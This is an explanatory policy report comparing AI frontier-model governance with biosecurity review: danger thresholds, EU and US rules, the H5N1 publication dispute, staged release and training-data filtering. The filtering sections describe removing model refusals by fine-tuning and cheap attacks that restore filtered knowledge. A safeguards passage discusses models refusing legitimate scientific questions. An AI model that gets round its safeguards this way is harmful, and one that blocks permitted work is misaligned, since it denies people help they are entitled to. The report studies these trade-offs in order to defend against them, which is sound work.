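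The reasoning is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If $p$ is the chance that the model is dangerous, $B$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards, then adding them is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of safeguards, a 2% chance of it is enough to justify them, even for the model with the low score above. But one team might use "cannot rule out" for a 2% chance and another for a 30% chance, and neither company's definition settles which is right.

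A company may act first as a precaution and later reach a firmer judgement. According to the notes on Anthropic's policy, Mythos Preview, released in 2026, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. In cybersecurity, OpenAI likewise first announced that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had critical abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests then convinced the company that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards for release.

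### Who can refuse

At OpenAI, the people who can stop a release work for the company or sit on its board. The advisory group may seek opinions from outside experts. Outside testing takes place if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected breaches of the policy.

A system of danger thresholds and reviewers depends on how the company organises its staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

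Anthropic has given outsiders a little more influence. An April update to its policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company, request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The update did not give the trust a veto over releases.

The same history includes a frank review of the policy's first year. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right, but it was assessing its own compliance.

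Developers can also change the thresholds. Eight days before activating the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In May 2026 it reworded the threshold for new weapons. The old threshold covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although a model could presumably help such a team a great deal without replacing anyone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, after Astra had come close to the critical level.

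Some of these changes may be improvements, since developers wrote their first thresholds before any model came near them. But unlike a biologist applying for a federal grant, a developer writes the definition it is reviewed under, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a threshold or merely loosens it.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. The argument is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little if a saboteur can use the other. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a model, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. The least careful developer could still lower everyone else's standards, because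 it is easy to be slightly more protective than a very lax rival.

A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected more broadly, in a September letter to US senators, that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow. The signatories, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, therefore wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits.

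### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models with many uses, to assess and reduce the risks, including biological risk. But they don't need official approval before releasing a model.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. The experts who led the drafting call it "a voluntary tool", in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a provider has obeyed the Act. A provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

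The Code lets developers choose most of the details. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, describes how this makes biological evaluations hard to compare for the EU AI Office, which supervises the developers. Companies use different methods, baselines and formats. For example, OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic has measured uplift against those available in 2023.

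GovAI also found that evaluations concentrate on the standard public version of a model. They cover other versions less consistently, such as those in trusted access programmes, which give vetted users abilities withheld from the public. A test of the public version with all its safeguards on can't measure how much help a vetted user would get. The third problem is that the AI Office sees little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

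The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five:

- Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access programmes.
- Set up procedures for monitoring after release, escalating concerns and reporting incidents.
- Report how well safeguards work and how they stand up to attempts at biological misuse.
- Link each capability threshold to a named response.
- Report biological uplift in a standard format.

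Linking thresholds to responses would make it harder for a company to announce that a model had crossed a threshold and only then decide what response that required. A standard format would help the AI Office only if companies also agreed on what to measure. They have yet to agree even on how to measure safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) found no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard is effective or how it compares with another company's.

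Some of GovAI's proposals need the AI Office to issue guidance or revise the Code. The Office is also acquiring its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop biological evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium that includes GovAI. GovAI therefore has inside knowledge of the subject and also an interest in how much evaluation the Office asks for.

### The American bills

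Congress has moved quickly from asking for information to considering bans on releasing dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By December there were three more ambitious proposals, including a new version of FRONTIER. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

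| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Support | Two Democrats and a Republican | Democratic sponsor | Democratic sponsor |

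The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest of the three, according to Hashim and colleagues. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before public release. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence. In Transformer's view, it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

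Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so a standard written for today's models could be badly out of date by the time it applied. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with its precautionary safeguards. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

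### Four tests borrowed from research review

The history of biological research rules suggests some practical questions to ask of any threshold, starting with whether developers can tell that a rule applies to them. The EU relies partly on computing power, which is easy to check but, like a list of pathogens, can miss dangerous cases that fall outside the definition. Tech Policy Press points out that official guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and also expect it to generate language, or images or video from text. A protein-design model may not fit this description, however dangerous it is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, found the EU AI Act's wording ambiguous about one such model and argued that its developer should have to assess dual-use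 risks.

It is hard to ensure that reviewers are independent. Private verifiers could compete to find better tests. Andrew Freedman, who runs an organisation that advocates this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that they can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. But a verifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to be lenient, unless it is also held accountable for what happens after a model is released.

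Government evaluators avoid this conflict of interest, though they need enough staff and equipment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to pass a review before release is only as strong as the agency conducting the review, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It adds that because there are only about five leading developers to examine, the government might be faster and more independent than a private review industry built from nothing.

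AI rules cover privately funded work better than biology rules do. In biology, the July 2026 research policy mostly binds people who take federal funds. The AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the European market, regardless of who paid for the training. An American draft from June covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ArcaMax. Revenue is also a clear trigger, but a small company with a dangerous biological model would be exempt.

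A rule also needs a penalty. The AI Act allows fines on these providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and those that don't follow their own framework can face a civil penalty. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for this law and has a separate *Preparedness Framework* for practices that may go further than the law requires.

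Damages could deter developers more than fines, but the American proposals are not well suited to misuse. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, such as an agent breaking into a computer. A question-answering system takes no such action. If a saboteur used its advice to infect a region's maize, the act would be the saboteur's, and the farmers might find it hard to hold the developer liable under this provision.

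### Where the comparison with research review fails

A model has no single project to approve, so its reviewer has to judge all its possible uses in one decision. That decision also covers every user at once. If $N$ people have access, a share $m$ of them try to make a weapon, and the model raises each person's chance of success by $u$, the expected number of additional successes is

$$N \times m \times u$$

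Suppose 500 million people use a model, one in 10 million tries to make a weapon, and the model adds 2 percentage points to each attempt's chance of success. That gives 50 attempts and an expected one additional success. If only 1,000 people had access and were no more likely to misuse it, the expected number of additional successes would be 500,000 times smaller. The model's abilities are the same in both cases, so a threshold based on ability alone leaves out much of what determines the risk.

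A model can also change after approval. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if the company significantly changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting customers train it further or by releasing its parameters. This resembles the rule that a scientist must report unexpected results. However, a biology committee can still order the work to stop, while no reviewer can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them.

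Most leading AI developers don't need federal grants, so a government can't stop them from releasing a model by withholding money. It needs a law that lets it block the release, and evidence that will hold up if the company challenges the decision in court.

### The case against thresholds

Critics can fairly object that a threshold makes a vague judgement look like a measurement. Ability increases gradually, and no natural line separates a model that gives "meaningful" help from one that doesn't. Even the best evidence is too imprecise to show which side of a line a model falls on. In the eight-week laboratory trial of novices, the combined estimate for a typical task was compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

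Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company's finding that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. The February 2026 version of the policy added regular reports that estimate the risk from all the company's released models together. According to AiNews, these appear every three to six months.

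Such reports can express doubt better than a yes-or-no verdict, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. A company that waits until launch week to choose a figure will be tempted to pick one its model satisfies. A rough threshold chosen in advance at least gives employees and regulators something to hold the company to. It works best when the policy also sets out what happens in doubtful cases, which the rule about dangers that developers can't rule out partly does.

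Another objection is that safeguards can hinder legitimate science. A developer that adds them whenever it has doubts will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and an agronomist studying a maize fungus may be refused useful advice. People who miss a discovery this way seldom know it, so the loss is easy to overlook. Anthropic expected its 2025 safeguards to cause refusals only on a very narrow set of topics, but that was a forecast made at launch.

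How much science loses depends on the safeguard as well as the threshold. Monitoring lets the agronomist have the answer while the developer watches for signs of misuse, and vetting can restore access for people with a good reason to ask. OpenAI tells its advisory group to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible. But neither company's policy limits how many legitimate questions a safeguard may block, so a review can find a safeguard adequate without anyone having counted how many it blocks.

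A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, questions whether misuse deserves so much attention. It argues that if a model runs only on the developer's computers, small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before anything catastrophic happens, and the developer can then withdraw the model. This argument is reasonable for harms that build up gradually, such as fraud. It is weaker for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attempt could be catastrophic, and withdrawing the model would not erase the answers that people had already saved.

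## Deciding what to publish, withhold or keep out of training data

A decision to publish dangerous knowledge cannot be reversed once people have read it. Biologists faced this decision most publicly in 2011 and 2012, when the US government asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu. AI developers face it when they release a model's parameters and, earlier, when they choose its training data.

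### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it by early 2012 had died. It hardly ever spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily. To find out, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people. Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012), but accounts differed on how lethal Fouchier's was.

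Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The government asked NSABB, its biosecurity advisers, to review both. The board unanimously recommended publishing the general result without the methods or other details that would let others repeat the work. Its members explained why in an article in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They wanted governments to know that the virus could adapt to mammals and to prepare for it, but thought that spreading the method widely would be irresponsible. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences.

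HHS passed the request, which had no legal force, to the authors and editors in December 2011. Butler reported in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that both journals had agreed in principle, provided the government found a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

### Why redaction failed

The journals' condition mattered because redaction has a cost as well as a benefit. Let $H$ be the expected harm from publishing the details and $B$ the benefit to legitimate users. Suppose a share $r$ of the harm would happen anyway, because capable attackers could work out what was missing, and a private channel would deliver a share $s$ of the benefit. Redaction is then better than full publication when

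$$(1-r)\,H > (1-s)\,B$$

For example, if $H$ is 10, $B$ is 6 and $r$ is 0.5 (all invented values), redaction prevents 5 units of harm. Without a private channel, it also loses all 6 units of benefit, so full publication is better. A channel that delivers half the benefit reduces that loss to 3, which makes redaction better.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the two papers. Some thought $r$ was high, because the teams had used well-known techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could fill in the gaps. They also thought $s$ was close to zero. Nobody had decided who would qualify for the details, who would choose among applicants, or how laboratories around the world would keep a shared secret. National and international laws also made a quick solution harder. The group agreed that redaction was not viable for these papers, although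 a channel for sharing redacted details might be needed in future. It favoured full publication after a delay that would allow time to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety.

Since 1985, US policy has been to classify basic research if national security requires control and otherwise leave it unrestricted, with no obvious option in between. Classification would have been a poor fit for details that health officials in many countries needed to read.

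The Geneva group was not neutral, since most of its members were flu researchers and Fouchier and Kawaoka both took part. Butler also quotes outsiders. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and biodefence expert, saw little to gain from restricting papers that many flu researchers had already read, and thought stricter laboratory safety was more urgent. David Fidler, an expert in security law, pointed out that the meeting had not settled the dispute, because the US government still opposed full publication.

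### The revised papers and the votes

Both authors revised their papers to clarify what they had found, and NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously. It supported publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions by 12 votes to 6, once the author had made some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

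| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | The mutations did not appear to make a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets | Fouchier's virus did spread this way, and seemed as lethal as the natural strain it came from |
| Use in tracking the virus | Health officials could watch for similar mutations in nature and choose better vaccine strains | Natural viruses might evolve differently, and watching for these mutations could distract from more important ones |
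| International cooperation | Withholding the details could damage the sharing on which pandemic preparation depends | Cooperation was essential, but publication was unlikely to bring its full benefits soon |

Much of this disagreement was about facts, especially how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. Even the majority did not think everything should be published. The board advised leaving out any further information that would help somebody make a highly lethal and easily spread virus.

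The 12 votes also don't show how many members thought full publication was the best option. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had ruled out redaction before the meeting, so members could choose only full publication or none. A member who preferred redaction but thought full publication was better than none would have voted with the majority. Every member had supported redaction in December, though new evidence later changed some minds.

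HHS and NIH accepted the advice in April. The Dutch government had more legal power over Fouchier's paper because it required him to get an export licence, which it granted later that month. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Complaints about the process

In a leaked letter to NIH, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the agency's choice of agenda and speakers had made the result predictable. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter; it appeared in CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directed. The experts who advised on how easily others could copy the work did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect them. Nobody who worked in front-line surveillance was there to say whether the data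 would help. Osterholm called the classified security briefing useless, partly because it did not cover careless scientists who might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises a reply in which NIH's Amy Patterson denied any bias. She wrote that officials with experience of surveillance had attended, that many members had found the briefing thorough, and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda. Osterholm said he had recommended independent experts whom NIH didn't invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions. Outsiders can't judge a classified briefing, but they can more easily assess the conflict of interest. Flu researchers know best how hard an experiment is to copy, but they also have the most to lose from restrictions. A board could avoid this conflict by consulting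 people who use the same techniques on other viruses.

Osterholm's most lasting objection was that the board had put off the real decision. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further mutation that was not in the paper, and publishing it would raise the same questions. NSABB agreed that the manuscript stage is too late to start managing such problems. By then the virus exists, colleagues may have heard the results at conferences, and reviewers can change only what the paper says. For this reason, the 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern moved attention to the funding stage.

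NSABB's members also agreed, whichever way they had voted, that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need for them. Patterson said work on this was continuing. By then, however, those involved in the discussions had concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, if at all.

### What journals usually do

Journals had faced similar decisions before and had nearly always published. In 2001 the Journal of Virology published in full the Australian study in which researchers trying to make a contraceptive for pest mice had produced the more dangerous mousepox virus. In 2003 the editors of Science, Nature and other journals said in a joint statement on security that papers must contain enough detail for others to check the work. They added that an editor might sometimes have to change or refuse a paper whose likely harm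 outweighed its benefit, but they gave no method for weighing the two.

Two cases tested this statement in 2005. HHS asked the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences not to publish a mathematical study of how an attacker might contaminate milk with botulinum toxin. The journal delayed the paper, met officials and then published it, arguing that the important facts were already public and the analysis would help people protect the milk supply. Later that year, NSABB reviewed a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus shortly before Science published it. The board approved publication, but the editor of Science said the journal would have published the paper without approval unless the government had classified it.

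Withholding worked better in 2013, when researchers in California published the discovery of what they believed was a new botulinum toxin but left out its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin for it. The sequence became public after tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked. The researchers chose to withhold the sequence themselves, they left out only a small part, and it was clear what would make publication safe. With the bird flu papers, the government asked for details to be withheld, those details were the main scientific content, and no single discovery would have made them harmless.

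Few manuscripts get a security review. The American Society for Microbiology's journals received nearly 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. About 300 of them concerned select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law allows only registered laboratories to hold, and the society screened only two of these further. In a 2011 survey of biomedical journals, David Resnik and colleagues found that fewer than a tenth of the editors who replied had a written policy on dual-use papers. About 6% said they had reviewed such research in the previous five years. Dangerous manuscripts may be this rare, but editors without a policy may also fail to recognise them.

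### Cryptography papers in the 1980s

Cryptographers tried a voluntary system in which a government agency, rather than editors, reviewed papers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, feared that academic research would help foreign governments protect their messages. In 1981 a study group of academics and the agency's chief lawyer proposed that authors send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. Many took part, and the agency objected to few papers.

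A 1989 case showed how little such requests could achieve once copies were circulating. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but outside reviewers already had the paper, and one copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet. A compulsory system would have faced another obstacle, since a federal court ruled in 1996 that the US Constitution protects computer code as speech.

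Open publication worked well for cryptography because researchers found weaknesses in published codes and replaced them, and banks and online shops now depend on the results. The argument for openness is weaker for pathogens, because a programmer can fix a broken code within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes much longer. Research on AI models includes both kinds of case. Publishing a way past a model's safeguards may help its developer repair them, but no such repair is possible for a dangerous biological method that a model has explained.

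### A channel for sensitive details

In 2025 *Science* accepted an arrangement much like the one missing in 2012. In the Paraphrase Project, Microsoft researchers had found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening systems of companies that make DNA no longer recognised them. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes how the researchers first worked in confidence with these companies and others to improve the screening, and published only after many companies had adopted the improvements. Security researchers handle newly discovered software flaws in the same way.

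The researchers then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to do with their data and code. Some wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, and some wanted restraint. The researchers settled on controlled access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material comes in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

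Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. Under the plan, material can be released once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

The arrangement resolves several questions that participants at the Geneva meeting could not. It names an organisation to make the decisions, sets out what applicants must show and provides funding. It was also in place when the paper came out, whereas NSABB asked for redaction and left the government to find a way to share the redacted details afterwards.

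The IBBIS scheme is still narrower than the general system NSABB asked the government for, which could serve health officials around the world, perhaps during an outbreak. IBBIS shares one project's material with researchers who can wait for a committee. Confidentiality depends on signed agreements, and a lawsuit can't retrieve a leaked file. The Microsoft team could also reduce the danger before publishing by improving the screening, but nobody could have done the same for an influenza virus. The scheme shows that willing authors, a journal and an independent body can share dangerous details selectively, but it hasn't been tested in cases where the authors object or a foreign government demands access.

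### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, in stages. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others, so it first released only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had already released their own copy of the full model, which took about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 is primitive by today's standards, and the fears about it now look exaggerated, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in advance.

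Delay is useful when it gives a developer time to learn something that would change the decision. Suppose a month's delay costs users a benefit $b$, and there is a chance $q$ that $m$ months of testing would reveal a danger that the developer could then avoid. If releasing the model too early would cause harm $H$ in that case, waiting is worthwhile when

$$qH > mb$$

If people can use a model only through the developer's website, $H$ is mostly the harm done before the developer notices and withdraws the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so $H$ then includes all the harm people ever do with the copies. This makes the case for waiting much stronger before an open release. The case is weaker if someone else is about to release a similar model, as happened with GPT-2, because delay then prevents little of the harm.

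Open release lets outside researchers study the model and correct its faults, and it keeps a few companies from controlling all access to it. But the developer can no longer monitor questions or block answers, and users can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on texts they choose. Releasing a model's parameters also reveals more than publishing a paper, because the model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers and an editor can't remove part of it as they could cut a paragraph from a manuscript. The closest thing to redaction is to keep dangerous texts out of the training data.

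### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch with and without texts on dangerous biology. Their filter first searched each document for listed technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, stayed in without further checks. A small AI model then read the others and rejected those it judged dangerous. This model added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

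The researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the main training data. A study of a maize fungus might easily contain two of the listed words, so the strict filter would remove it, while the second stage of the two-stage filter might classify it as harmless. In the final phase of training, where the researchers compared the two filters, the strict one removed about 9% of the documents and the two-stage one about 5%.

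Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. The team tested them with questions on harmless biology that is closely related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the researchers also used stricter versions. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that hid the list of possible answers. Filtering did not noticeably hurt their performance in other subjects.

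The more important test was whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology, and the models were still more resistant than models with other safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid a rival method.

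Filtering can't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard reduced this problem by disrupting a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. An attacker who already has the right passage may not need much help from a model, though it could still explain the passage or connect it with others.

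Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Removing abusive language doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it, perhaps because abuse requires no specialist knowledge. Filtering gathers dangerous documents into a single collection, which is itself an information hazard, and O'Brien and colleagues did not release theirs.

### How long the ignorance lasts

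The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is no great obstacle but argue that data might be. The texts they used for the attack came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. An attacker would need texts that were dangerous, not just related to the subject, and enough expertise to choose them.

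For specialised biological models, the data can be much easier to find. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on the amino acid sequences of proteins, leaving out proteins from viruses. This made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but it stayed about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $80 or less. The sequences came from a public database, so an attacker wouldn't need to pay experts to assemble them.

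The filter's effect also varied between virus families. Most of the drop in performance came from the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well with the filter as without it. An average score across viral proteins could therefore make a filter look far more protective against a particular threat than it was.

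Filtering has worked better on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that it hurt them more and that recovery took more effort. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a similar trend for language models, using a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. On the unwanted subject, a filtered model of 1.8 billion parameters did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The largest language models are far bigger than any of these, so the trend may not continue.

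However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a test in which one kind of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, a model whose parameters OpenAI had released. It also leaves open whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless texts, much as the Geneva group expected scientists to fill the gaps in a redacted paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that filtering seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow behaviour, but removing a broad field also removes much that an honest scientist might ask about.

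*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering training data among the most durable defences for open models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. That ranking seems right for language models, where the alternatives are weaker. Filtering is a poor reason to release a biological model, however, because anyone can download the sequences that were filtered out. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify open release.

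### Biosecurity Data Levels

Filtering data out of a training set stays effective for longer if the data are hard to obtain elsewhere. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends controlling access to the most dangerous biological data before AI developers can collect them. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what a model could learn from the data. Each level keeps the safeguards of the one below and adds more.

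| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biology | Open to all | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed by the data provider | Access records, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | People with confirmed identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
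| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a particular use | A secure research environment, decoy data, continuous risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | People who have passed screening in advance | Facial recognition, monitoring shared between institutions |

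A plain genetic sequence from a maize virus would belong in BDL-1. Data on a maize fungus would stay in BDL-0, because the higher levels cover only viruses. The upper levels mostly cover measurements that link changes in a virus to their effects. Bloomfield and colleagues think a model needs such measurements because living cells are too complex for it to predict these effects from sequences alone.

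At the two highest levels, researchers would use the data in a secure environment. They would send in their code, run it on computers without open internet access, and take out only results that pass a check. They could not take away the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers in England already study patient records in this way, though training a large AI model would need far more computing power. Other safeguards on the list are not ready. A hidden mark may not survive editing, and Bloomfield and colleagues say it may be impossible to keep sensitive data permanently masked while people work with them.

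Under the proposal, the scientists in the bird flu case would have classified their data before collecting them, and a committee would have checked the classification by a guaranteed deadline, so the argument would have begun before there was a finished manuscript. Fouchier's measurements would probably have been BDL-4, and approved researchers could have studied them in the secure environment. But the levels apply only to data, and a paper can also explain a dangerous method in words. An editor would still have to decide what to do about such explanations.

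Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with a right of appeal for scientists. The rules would apply to everyone, including companies that take no government money. They should be precise enough to leave little to local judgement, unlike policies under which scientists must judge what they can reasonably anticipate. The levels don't yet meet this standard, since each covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. The board would have to replace that phrase with named virus families, types of data and quantities.

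The controls' most serious weakness is that they would cover only newly created data. The viral sequences that restored Maiwald and colleagues' models are already public, and no new rule can retrieve them. Some models also predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If these models keep improving, controls on other measurements will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise the levels.

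Restrictions would also be hardest to defend during an outbreak, when data on a dangerous virus are most useful. The proposal would lift them for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would have to decide this within days. At other times, the burden would fall on scientists whose employers reward them for open data and software, and who would get little credit for running a secure system.

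More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, argues for such controls. Pannu (2025), who also worked on the Science paper, testified to Congress and asked it to have the White House science office draw up a formal framework. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first rules if Congress is slow, though these would bind only the institutions that NIH funds.

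## Deciding who may ask what

Withholding a dangerous fact from everyone also withholds it from the scientists who would use it well. The alternative is to give it only to some people. The United States has controlled access to pathogens this way since the 1990s, through a licensing scheme called the select agent programme. AI developers have begun to build similar schemes to decide whose questions a model will answer.

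### The select agent programme

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a collection that supplied laboratories. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could charge him only with fraud in placing the order. The next year Congress required controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories that held these agents but never sent or received any did not have to register until 2002, when Congress extended the rules to possession and use.

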